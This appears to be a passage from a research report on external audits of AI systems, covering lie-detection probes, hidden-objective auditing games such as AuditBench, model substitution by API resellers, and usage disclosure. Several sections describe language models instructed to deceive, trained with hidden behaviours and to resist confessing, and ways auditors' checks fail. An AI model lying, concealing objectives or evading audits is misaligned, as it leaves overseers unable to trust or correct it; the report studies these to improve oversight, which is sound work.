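**Manipulated answers.** In the second task, the developer sometimes cheats by returning the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor sent. The substitute input is similar to the auditor's but gets the opposite answer. Goyal and colleagues measure the probe's performance by AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen manipulated response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

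With only the yes-or-no prediction, the probe scored about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries. Adding access to the raw score raised the average by 0.08, the last hidden layer by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the first layer by 0.05, for an average of about 0.69 with full access. That average includes probes with a single query per model, which did little better than chance.

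The value of access also depended on how carefully the developer cheated. In the main experiment, the developer chose substitutes with about the same model confidence as the real query. When Goyal and colleagues dropped this precaution, the raw score alone gave near-perfect detection. Their simulated developer also supplied the substitute's genuine activations. A real developer might fake these too, though Goyal and colleagues expect that to be harder than changing an answer.

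The result corrects a claim in Cen and Alur's earlier paper that black-box results are guaranteed to reflect how a system would behave in practice. The guarantee holds only if the developer passes on the system's real responses. Cen and Alur listed protection against manipulation as future work.

**Lies.** The third task uses four language models with published weights and 24 to 72 billion parameters. A hidden instruction tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and a user then asks whether a simple statement is true, such as "Bishkek is a name of a city". The probe receives the question and the reply, but not the instruction, and classifies the reply as a lie or not. The table gives average AUROC for the largest probes.

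| Model | 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Llama 70B | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.98 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

The middle column includes word probabilities. With the text of the replies alone, 3,000 transcripts gave an average of 0.86. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

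On average, access to one hidden layer improved the test more than 2,900 extra transcripts did, but most of this difference comes from Qwen. On Mistral the extra transcripts helped more than the layer, and on Gemma the two helped about equally. How well data can replace access therefore depends on the model, and Goyal and colleagues warn that an access requirement set by testing one model may be wrong for another.

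Deeper layers added little, on average 0.01 or less each. The probe received only an average of the activations over the whole reply, compressed from several thousand numbers to 256. A developer worried about leaks could perhaps give evaluators such a summary, which would probably reveal less about the weights than full access to activations.

The experiment probably understates what an auditor can do with text. The probe received only a compressed count of each reply's words and word fragments, without their order, which is not enough to interpret the reply or check its facts. Every lie in this task was a wrong answer to a question the model otherwise answered correctly, so an auditor with an encyclopedia could catch most of them from the text. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are lower bounds, because other methods may do better with the same resources. They also cite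 *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (2026), in which Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim found that white-box lie detectors had only a weak advantage over black-box ones.

### Unfamiliar kinds of lie

An auditor of a deployed model doesn't know in advance what kind of lie to look for, so Goyal and colleagues tested their trained probes on three new kinds of lie. In the first, the model denies knowing the answer to a dangerous question. In the second, it picks the wrong option in a multiple-choice question from a user with harmful aims. In the third, it describes its own character as the opposite of what it usually claims.

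With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie to 0.67 on the new kinds. On the multiple-choice lies, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance. More training data made the average slightly worse for probes with hidden layers. With all the layers, the score was about 0.70 after training on 100 transcripts and 0.67 after 3,000, though it rose for some combinations of model and lie. Larger probes raised the score by 0.03 on average. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie, and that extra access and data tuned them more closely to that one situation.

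Black-box access might work better here. The dataset's creators decided which replies were lies by questioning the same model under neutral conditions and comparing the answers. An auditor who can query the model could do the same. The method would fail on a model that lies consistently, but it doesn't require earlier examples of the same kind of lie. It was unavailable to the probes because the experiment used a fixed set of transcripts and allowed no follow-up questions.

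The experiments have other limits. The fairness and manipulation tasks used tiny networks with five inputs, trained on synthetic data. The lie task used real language models, but its lies came from a benchmark. The study tested no access deeper than activations, so it did not measure what auditors gain from gradients, fine-tuning or training data, which are central to Casper and colleagues' argument. It measured compute only as the size of the probe, which had at most 30,000 parameters per layer of access in the lie task, so the small gains from compute do not show how much an auditor could achieve by using large amounts of compute to search automatically for failures.

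### A model with a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues had four teams investigate a language model with a hidden objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data all uncovered the objective, but the fourth, which could only query the model through an interface, did not.

This is a clear case of deeper access succeeding where queries failed, but one game with one model and one objective cannot show how often that would happen. Only one team was limited to the interface, and its failure could be due to skill or luck as well as access. The successful teams all had both the weights and the training data, so the result doesn't show which they needed. If the training data contained clues to the objective, a team could have found them by reading the data, without any white-box method.

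*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested auditing tools on many more models. Marks was on the team, nearly all of whom came from Anthropic or its fellowship programme. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and then trained the models not to confess. The auditor was an AI agent based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. After each investigation, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another model judged whether any of them was right.

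The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a second model to write varied opening passages, which the model under test continued as plain text, outside the chat format. The next two best tools were also black-box and used a second model to vary the inputs. Without the second model, the same techniques were no better than ordinary chat.

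White-box tools helped with some models. Five such tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. They made little difference on models that had learned from example conversations. One tool, which altered activations to push the model towards honesty, reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%. Even the best black-box tools lost most of their advantage on the models most resistant to auditing, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession.

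Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools gave useful evidence when tested separately but did not help the auditing agent. The agent used them too little, could not separate the evidence from noise, or failed to draw the right conclusion from it. Access therefore does not guarantee a better audit. The benefit also depends on the auditor's skill, and a more capable auditor might have gained more from the white-box tools.

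*AuditBench* is consistent with the earlier game, because none of its tools provided training data. Its black-box tools also let an auditor do things the public cannot do in a chat window, such as write the beginning of the model's reply and sample text outside the chat format. An auditor of a closed model would need an interface that allows this.

### When queries can replace access

In another study, queries and computation made up for a lack of internal access. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models to predict outcomes for stroke patients. They made three flawed copies of each, such as one that underestimated the risk for one group of patients. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited all 32 models three times by writing code that ran them on inputs it chose. It found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 audits of flawed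 copies.

Liu and Yang also gave the auditor the weights of two unflawed neural networks, but its descriptions of the networks became barely more accurate. They did not test whether weights would help it find flaws. Of the 1,089 problems reported in the audits that a program could check, 60% failed the check, mostly because the problem was real but small. A script written by Liu and Yang, who knew what kinds of flaw to look for, found all 24 flaws.

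These models were easy to search. Each had only 25 inputs, and the groups with underestimated risk made up 6% to 13% of patients, so any reasonable sample would include many patients from those groups. A backdoor trigger in a language model would be far rarer.

An auditor can do without deeper access if the answer shows up often enough in the outputs. Outputs are enough to measure failure rates on a given set of queries and differences between groups. If a developer refuses to reveal a model's internals, an auditor measuring either of these loses little by accepting a larger query allowance instead.

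More queries can also help find hidden behaviour that appears in ordinary conversation, but they have to be varied. In *AuditBench*, a wider range of inputs helped more than the white-box tools did. Repeating similar queries would probably add much less. In the lie-detection task, the last transcripts that Goyal and colleagues added were mostly new replies about the same statements, which may be one reason the gains levelled off.

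In theory, an auditor can find rare triggers by running more queries instead of getting deeper access to the model, but the number of queries needed is usually impractical. Extra computing power helps most when the auditor also has gradients to guide the search, in which case it makes deeper access more valuable rather than replacing it.

An auditor cannot answer some questions with ordinary queries, no matter how many they run. Tests for suppressed abilities, for example, require fine-tuning. Finding out whether the developer ignored a warning requires the developer's internal records. If the developer controls the connection and can swap responses, the auditor needs activations or some other proof of where an answer came from.

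Goyal and colleagues recommend that rules specify access, data and compute together for each kind of audit, so that auditors and companies can bargain over the combination. Auditors sometimes get less than the minimum that Cen and Alur propose. For example, the outsiders who investigated the 2026 breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents could not query the main model involved.

To bargain over access, a researcher also needs to know roughly how much of one kind makes up for the lack of another. Drawing the level curves for a model requires every degree of access to it, including the access that its developer may be refusing. For a closed model, outsiders would have to estimate the curves from those of open models, which may not be a reliable guide. In the lie-detection task, one hidden layer was more useful than thousands of transcripts for some of the four open models but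 not for others.

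## Whether the system tested is the system in use

An audit result applies to the system that answered the auditor's queries, meaning one version of the model with one set of instructions, filters and settings. The company can change any of these without notice, or send some requests to a different model. If it does, the failure rate the auditor measured may no longer match the rate users experience.

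Developers' own assessments can also test a different version of a model from the one in use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 reports that experts tested whether an earlier version, without the training that makes the model refuse, could help with biological weapons. Anthropic did not directly compare that version with the final one, but expected their dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar.

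A result can stop applying in three ways:

- **A changed model.** The developer trains the model further or replaces it. A company that hosts the model may also quantize it, which means storing the weights less precisely to save memory.
- **A changed wrapper.** The model stays the same, but the company alters the instructions, filters or settings around it. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did, and Anthropic largely fixed this by updating the instructions on its claude.ai site. A test through the programming interface, where those instructions don't apply, would miss the improvement.
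- **A request passed to another model.** The company sends some requests elsewhere because the topic is sensitive, the servers are busy or the other model is cheaper.

If the company changes the model, the auditor has to repeat the tests. If it changes only the wrapper, findings about the model alone still hold, but those about the whole system may not. If it reroutes only some requests, the results may be right for most users but wrong for those who ask about the rerouted topics.

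### Prime numbers in 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known study of such changes. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on several tasks, including identifying whether a number is prime. The first version of the paper used 500 numbers, all prime, and Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported the result as a complete reversal in apparent accuracy. A revised version added 500 composite (non-prime) numbers.

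| Questions | March version correct | June version correct |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 primes and 500 composites | 84.0% | 51.1% |

*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor to the paper's first version, tested the model on 500 composite numbers. The March version called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. Neither was checking for factors, so the March version scored higher on the original test only because every number in it was prime. On an equal mix of primes and composites, both versions would have scored about 50%.

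The revised test still shows a drop of 33 points, probably because its composites were easier than Narayanan and Kapoor's. Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even, while Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30. If the March version again got 97.6% of the primes right, its overall score of 84.0% means it got about 70% of Chen and colleagues' composites right. The same change in GPT-4 therefore looks like a fall of 95 points, 33 points or almost nothing, depending on which numbers are tested.

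Much of the 33-point drop came from a change in how the model followed instructions. The prompt asked it to think step by step. The March version wrote out its reasoning, averaging 638 characters per answer, while the June version usually replied with just yes or no. Without that instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability (what it can do) from its behaviour (what it does in response to a particular prompt). Developers regularly fine-tune a model after its main training, which can change its behaviour a great deal while leaving most of its capabilities intact. Narayanan and Kapoor found no evidence that GPT-4 had lost capability.

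The distinction between capability and behaviour affects which old results an auditor can still use. A finding that a model can help design a weapon probably still holds after fine-tuning, even if the model now refuses to help. A failure rate may not hold, because it measures behaviour. For example, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 was less willing to answer sensitive questions in June than in March. A refusal rate measured in March would therefore have been wrong by June, whether or not the model had lost any ability.

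Chen and colleagues could compare the two versions only because OpenAI offered both to programmers as dated snapshots. The software developer Simon Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 was getting worse, but thought the lack of release notes might matter more, since nobody could build dependable software on a model that changed in undocumented ways.

### Comparing two samples of text

Outsiders can check for some changes without the company's help. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a statistical test for this. The auditor sends the same prompts many times to a reference copy of the model and to the company's endpoint, the address at which it offers that model to customers' programs. A model that samples its words at random can give different answers to the same prompt, so the auditor compares the two full sets of answers rather than individual answers.

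The version of the test that worked best counts the positions at which two answers have the same character or word fragment. In simplified form:

distance = average match within the reference sample + average match within the endpoint's sample − 2 × average match between the samples

Suppose two reference answers to the same prompt match at 12 positions on average, two endpoint answers at 14, and a reference answer and an endpoint answer at 10. The distance is 12 + 14 − 2 × 10 = 6. If both samples came from the same distribution, the three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero. To test whether chance could produce a 6, the auditor pools the answers, shuffles them into two new groups and recalculates the distance, perhaps 1,000 times. If only three shuffles give 6 or more, the endpoint is almost certainly not serving the same distribution as the reference.

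In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test detected quantized and watermarked models with a median success rate of 77.4%. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made.) The test also detected light fine-tuning more than half the time, even when the training examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia, so fine-tuning for one purpose can detectably change answers about something else.

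Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints from nine companies in the summer of 2024. All offered versions of Llama, whose weights Meta publishes, so the researchers could run the reference copy themselves. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints deviated from Meta's weights, including all four at Perplexity, one of which differed from the original Llama about as much as Llama differs from GPT-3.5. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed optimisations that would alter the outputs.

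A mistake in handling a sampling setting can cause a deviation, so a deviation doesn't prove that a company is dishonest or that its version is worse. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and all of Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses his role and says that he did not share the work with the company before publication.

The method is less informative for closed models, because outsiders have no reference copy. They can compare an endpoint's current answers with its earlier ones, which may reveal that something changed but not whether it was the model or the wrapper. They also cannot confirm that the earlier answers came from the model the developer described. An external evaluator who tests a model before release could partly solve this by saving a set of answers and comparing them with the public version's answers after launch, but would need to know the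 settings of both versions.

### Companies that try to pass the test

Gao and colleagues did not consider a company that tries to fool the auditor. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, study *model substitution*, in which a company advertises one model and secretly serves a cheaper one. The company could recognise prompts from well-known benchmarks and send only those to the advertised model. It could also swap models on a random share of requests, or instruct the cheaper model to identify itself as the advertised one.

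Text alone gave only weak evidence of the subtler swaps. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell a model's answers from those of its quantized copy, but the classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Cai and colleagues also got much poorer results from model equality testing than Gao and colleagues did. On smaller models, the test detected quantization less than 20% of the time, even when the company used the quantized copy for every request. Word probabilities gave stronger evidence, but four of the 11 providers that Cai and colleagues surveyed in March 2025, including Anthropic, did not offer them.

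*API-TAIL* (2026) considers a company that saves money by answering a small share of requests with a different model, so most answers still come from the advertised one. The only output its method uses is the returned text, but the auditor also needs the advertised model's weights. Undocumented temperatures, default instructions and other settings complicate the test too, because they can change an honest company's answers even when it uses the advertised model.

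*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports a test that flagged 78% of swaps to a different base model but only 8% of cases in which the same model ran at a slightly different temperature. However, the test also flagged 61% of cases in which the same model spent more or less effort on reasoning. Since many companies let this setting vary, an auditor who doesn't know how it was set could easily mistake an honest adjustment for a swap.

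Ordinary users have even less access, typically through a fixed interface with no control over sampling. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) therefore relies only on the reasoning summaries that some services display.

Some published studies have probably used a different model from the one they name. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that claim to pass requests on to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. It found that 187 academic papers had used these services, including 116 accepted by conferences or journals. Researchers turn to them because official access is expensive or unavailable in their country, so restrictions on access can make research less reliable.

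Zhang and colleagues audited 24 endpoints at three of the resellers. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers to special prompts with those of known models. On a medical exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. Harmfulness scores ranged from slightly below the official model's to nearly twice as high, so a safety study using these endpoints could have understated or overstated the model's harmfulness. Fingerprints are probabilistic evidence, and Zhang and colleagues do not extend their findings to the other 14 services. The audit covered resellers, so it doesn't show that developers secretly swap their own models.

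### Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would sometimes weaken its own model's answers without telling the user. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners. Both use the same weights, but Fable 5 has more safeguards. When its classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or one from someone apparently trying to copy the model's abilities, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that it would tell users each time Opus 4.8 answered instead, and that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

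The system card described a different safeguard for requests about developing frontier language models, such as designing the infrastructure to train them. Willison (2026) preserved the original wording, which Anthropic has since replaced. Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would limit its effectiveness in ways that would "not be visible to the user". The methods included rewriting the prompt, altering the model's activations and adding a small set of extra trained weights. Rewriting the prompt changes the wrapper, while the other two methods change how the model computes its answer. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

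Researchers objected within hours. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) reports in Fortune that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to leading models for his work in this way. Anthropic told her it would make the safeguard visible and apologised for having "made the wrong tradeoff". By 11 June it had revised the system card, which now describes a visible switch to an Opus model for these requests too.

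The two arrangements would affect a researcher's results very differently. Suppose a researcher gives 1,000 programming tasks to Fable 5 in the app, and the classifiers send 100 cybersecurity tasks to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 solves 80% of its 900 tasks and Opus 4.8 solves 60% of its 100. The overall score is 78%, which is also what a user with the same tasks would get. Because the app identifies the rerouted answers, the researcher can also report 80% for Fable 5 alone.

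Fable 5 blocks such requests by default when they come through the programming interface, and it returns a reason. A researcher who counted the blocked requests as failures would get 72%, but could see why and correct for it. In Anthropic's own results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of computer tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. Anthropic attributes such gaps to the safeguards.

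Suppose that the 100 tasks are about training large models, and that the hidden safeguard cuts Fable 5's success on them from 80% to 50%. The answers look ordinary, so the researcher concludes that Fable 5 is poor at AI development. Running more tasks would make the estimate more precise without correcting it. Anthropic said it added the safeguard because models might speed up AI development, and the error would hide that risk. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, complained to his followers that Anthropic could still use its top model for this work. If so, outsiders would have underestimated what the model could do in internal deployment.

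A random check would probably have missed the safeguard. If it affected 0.03% of requests, a representative sample of 1,000 would have about a 74% chance of containing no affected requests. Wikipedia prompts like those Gao and colleagues used would probably never trigger it. Outsiders learned that the safeguard existed from Anthropic's description in a 319-page document, but researchers also needed to know which answers it had altered.

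### Disclosures that would fix the record

A few disclosures would allow outsiders to connect a test result to the system in use. Each has a cost for the developer.

| Disclosure | What it allows | Developer's reason to withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Version identifiers for the model and the wrapper | Attaching a result to an exact system | Frequent small updates are tedious to label |
| Change log | Deciding which tests to repeat | Details could help people evade filters or copy engineering methods |
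| Notice of retirement | Finishing or repeating a study in time | A dangerous fault may require immediate withdrawal |
| Stable research version | Repeating an experiment on the same system | Old versions use computing power and keep known flaws |
| Notice of routing | Separating one model's answers from another's | Attackers can use the notices to find a filter's limits |

Version identifiers are the easiest disclosure to justify, since a date or serial number reveals almost nothing about how a system works. A change log can also be brief. It could record that a filter for medical questions changed on a certain day without explaining how the filter works, and an auditor would know to repeat the medical tests. According to Goldman, after Anthropic quietly changed its programming tool Claude Code earlier in 2026, developers complained that the change had made it perform worse. With a change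 log, they would at least have known what to test.

Stable versions cost more to provide. In 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor complained that OpenAI maintained its snapshots for only a few months, which made research hard to reproduce. Bucknall and Trager recommend that developers keep a few versions for approved researchers, which would be less wasteful than keeping every version online for everyone. Access could still be interrupted. Anthropic once suspended all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before restoring it, and any study using them at the time would have had to stop.

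Anthropic gave a serious reason for hiding its safeguard. In a statement that Willison reproduces, the company explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower, so it catches fewer harmless requests and can be released sooner. When the company reversed the decision, it warned that users might see more false alarms. Its reason counts against telling every user immediately, but a developer could still hide a safeguard from the public while marking the affected answers for vetted researchers, or giving them a list after their tests.

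All of these disclosures depend on the company labelling its systems truthfully. In the papers that Zhang and colleagues examined, requests to shadow APIs used the official model names, but those names did not guarantee which model answered. Developers could publish sample outputs for each version, so that anyone using a reseller could compare them with what they receive. To check a closed model's own developer, outsiders would need evidence the developer cannot easily fake, such as a signed fingerprint from a secure enclave.

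## Disclosure of where and how a model is used

To estimate the risk from a system, an evaluator needs to know where and how people use it, as well as which version is in use and how often it fails on test queries. The nonprofit Partnership on AI calls information about where and how people use a system "usage information". The list in its *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models* includes inputs and outputs, use by geography, sector and purpose, total chat time, and the applications that customers build. Incident reports come under a separate heading.

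Deployment disclosure for a risk estimate covers seven main items. Each affects at least one factor in the formula exposures × failure rate × harm per failure.

| Item | What the company would disclose | What it changes in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Deployers and sectors | Who has built the model into which products | Harm per failure, which is higher in a hospital than in a game |
| Volume | Conversations or requests per day for each product | Exposures |
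| User groups | Shares of users who are, for example, children or patients | Harm per failure, and the failure rate if the model serves some groups worse |
| Languages | Share of use in each language | Failure rate, which may be higher in less common languages |
| Tasks | What people ask the system to do | Failure rate, because test queries should match real ones, and harm per failure |
| Safeguards | Filters, age checks and human review in each product | Failure rate and harm per failure |
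| Incidents | Known failures and the damage they caused | Harm per failure, with a check on the predicted number of failures |

### One model, two uses

Suppose a developer rents one model to two customers. One runs a translation website that handles 10 million requests a day, and the other runs a mental-health support app that handles 20,000 conversations a day. The developer publishes only the total, about 10 million uses a day.

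Suppose also that the model makes a serious translation error in 1 of every 10,000 requests, or 1,000 errors a day. In the support app, 1% of conversations involve a user who is thinking about suicide, and the model gives a dangerous answer in 5% of those, which comes to ten dangerous answers a day. The translation site has a hundred times as many failures, but most cause only confusion or embarrassment, while any of the ten dangerous answers could contribute to a death. If the support app tripled in size, the model would give 30 dangerous answers a day, but the published total would rise by only 0.4%.

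Reporting each customer's volume separately would reveal this growth. A breakdown by language would mainly affect the estimate for translation, because an average of 1 in 10,000 could combine a very low error rate for French with a much higher one for Somali. Information about user groups would mainly affect the estimate for the support app, where it matters a lot whether users are adults or 14-year-olds.

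Knowing only the sector can mislead an evaluator. If 1% of the translation requests are for medicine labels or hospital letters, and their error rate is the same as for other requests, the site makes ten serious medical errors a day. That equals the number of dangerous answers in the support app, and only a breakdown by task would show it.

Safeguards also have to fit the use. Passing suicidal users to a human counsellor might cut the app's ten dangerous answers to one. The same safeguard on the translation site could stop someone from translating a friend's message asking for help. The evaluator can then check the estimate against incident reports. The estimate is about 300 dangerous answers a month, so if the app has recorded two, either the estimate is far too high or the app's staff are missing most of them.

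A general chatbot serves both purposes in one product, so a list of customers would not separate them. In 2025 OpenAI published a large study of how people use ChatGPT. According to The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched*, 1.9% of conversations concerned relationships, feelings or personal reflection, which OpenAI's researchers called "fairly small". They contrasted this with other research that found therapy to be a core use of chatbots. But ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in July 2025 (Harvard Gazette, 2025). If the same share holds for messages, about 50 million a day concerned these topics. The study excluded minors, so it gives no figure for one of the groups that matter most in a mental-health assessment.

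### What developers and customers don't know

The developer in the example can count the requests from each customer but may not know what the customer has built. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) surveyed 13 developers for *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Two of them, IBM and Writer, sell mainly to businesses and say they lack information from deployers about how much people use their models and for what. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) finds that companies hosting their own services can track use without compromising privacy, but that guidance on reporting the impacts of open models is hard to put into practice.

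Customers may know little about the models they use. In the survey by Wan and colleagues, Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI met none of the criteria for disclosing information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. All 13 developers published a change log, but six had no public protocol for numbering and retiring versions. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evaluations of how well their safeguards worked.

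The maker of the support app may therefore not know how the model responds to suicidal users, and the developer may not know that such users are talking to its model. An evaluator would need information from both companies. Partnership on AI concentrates on developers, which it considers well placed to collect and combine information about their systems' impacts. This makes sense for hosted models, because a developer could require customers to report their sector, user groups and incidents as a condition of service. It works less well for downloaded weights, because the developer may have no continuing contact with the people who use them.

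### The Transparency Index

Wan and colleagues' survey is the third edition of an index by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT. It scores each developer on 100 one-point indicators, of which 34 cover the resources that went into the model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and oversight. The team asked 23 developers to submit reports, and seven did. It compiled reports on another six from public sources, with help from an AI agent that searched for documents. Two people scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Developers could then respond, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

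The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while Midjourney and xAI scored 14. Part of the fall may come from a harder test, because 55 of the indicators were new and only nine were unchanged. But some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

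Twelve indicators concern use and impact. The five on usage data cover which distribution channels the developer has usage data for, how much the model is used, what people use it for, where they live, and how long the company keeps their data. The seven on impact cover the main products built on the model inside and outside the company, the number of users of the company's own products, the split between consumers and businesses, the largest business customers, the largest government contracts, and the benefits of deployment. On average, developers met 25% of the usage data indicators and 29% of the impact indicators.

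| Developer | Usage data (out of 5) | Impact (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | 5 | 6 |
| IBM | 4 | 6 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 2 |
| AI21 Labs | 1 | 5 |
| Midjourney | 1 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 1 |
| Amazon | 1 | 0 |
| Google | 0 | 2 |
| Meta, Mistral | 0 | 1 |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI | 0 | 0 |

These scores overstate what an evaluator can learn. A developer can earn a point by disclosing that it doesn't have the information and naming the company that does. This probably explains how Writer got full marks on usage data, even though Wan and colleagues found that no company gives detailed statistics on how much its models are used. OpenAI's one point on usage data was for its data retention policy, which doesn't describe what people do with the model.

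None of the twelve indicators covers users' ages or the languages they write in, so a developer could get full marks without revealing whether teenagers use its model for emotional support. Incidents come under a separate group of indicators on monitoring, where the average was 43%.

Partnership on AI's 2026 report reviewed more than 150 sources on 13 developers, including Cohere, Microsoft and Stability AI (Smith, 2026, *Report on foundation model impacts released*). The first two had declined to take part in the index, and Stability AI had not replied. The report finds that the public has more information than ever about AI use and its possible effects on jobs, but doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. For instance, developers report child sexual abuse material, but the prevalence of other misuse remains unknown. Exposure is therefore becoming easier to estimate, but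 harm per failure is not. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that documented incidents are increasing, but without knowing how many people use each system, one can't tell whether the systems are failing more often or getting more use.

### Figures that outsiders can't check

The index team gathered most of its information in mid-2025, and developers have published more since. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) uses a sample of messages sent between July 2024 and September 2026 to give regularly updated figures on where people use ChatGPT and how much they use it for work. It covers accounts that individuals manage, and OpenAI publishes separate figures for organisations. OpenAI's *2026Q1 update* (2026) lists health-related documentation among the fastest-growing workplace tasks, which could prompt an evaluator to add medical records to a test set. Anthropic has analysed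 about 400,000 sessions of its programming tool Claude Code, from about 235,000 people.

Averages don't show how unevenly people use these products. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* points out that outsiders don't know how much of ChatGPT's output goes to a small group of heavy users. A million users who each send ten messages a day produce the same total as 10,000 users who each send a thousand. The distribution affects the mental-health estimate because much of the concern is about people who spend long hours with a chatbot.

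As Guo reports in *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel says that no independent source can corroborate the companies' figures. Outsiders cannot redraw a company's sample, check how its software labelled the messages, or find out which results it decided not to publish. Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, a public platform that analyses real AI conversations. Researchers can compare the companies' figures with results from such projects, but people who share their conversations may not be typical users.

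### Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers

In August 2026 Anthropic published the results of a pilot in which outsiders studied its usage data. The announcement, Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, describes it as probably the first time that external researchers had run public independent studies on an AI company's own usage data. The researchers came from Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab and METR. They used Anthropic Insights, formerly called Clio, which works as follows:

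1. The researchers write questions to ask about every conversation, such as whether Claude pushes back on the user.
2. Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers the questions for each one.
3. The system counts the multiple-choice answers. It groups similar free-text answers into clusters, and Claude writes a description of each cluster.
4. The system drops or merges clusters that contain too few conversations or accounts. Anthropic's staff review the rest.
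5. The researchers receive the descriptions and counts, but never the conversations.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that each team had its own sample of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford studied the Claude.ai chat service, and METR studied Claude Code. The samples came from individual users' accounts and excluded Team and Enterprise accounts and businesses that build on Claude through its API. The data would therefore not include a translation site or support app like those in the example.

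The contracts let Anthropic review the work on four grounds: users' privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and research accuracy. They explicitly allowed the teams to publish findings that were inconvenient for the company. Anthropic asked for some corrections to descriptions of its method. Before handing over the data, it removed or edited 1.8% to 3.3% of each team's clusters, covering 3.0% to 4.3% of the conversations, and explained each change. Where users had broken its policies, Anthropic shared what they had attempted but not how they had got around its safeguards.

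These percentages exclude one Oxford question. Anthropic removed all the results for it because it suspected that poor wording had produced misleading clusters. The reason is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic also paid for the runs, chose teams it already knew, and had the final say over which data to share. The teams had much more freedom than people who can only read a company's own study, but they still relied on Anthropic to select and process the evidence.

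The Stanford team found that in more than half of the conversations, people gave Claude consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves. The new result matters for estimating harm per failure, since mistakes in these tasks do more harm. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, people set the direction and Claude assisted, and they usually adapted its output before using it. This review could catch some errors, though people varied in how well they understood what Claude produced.

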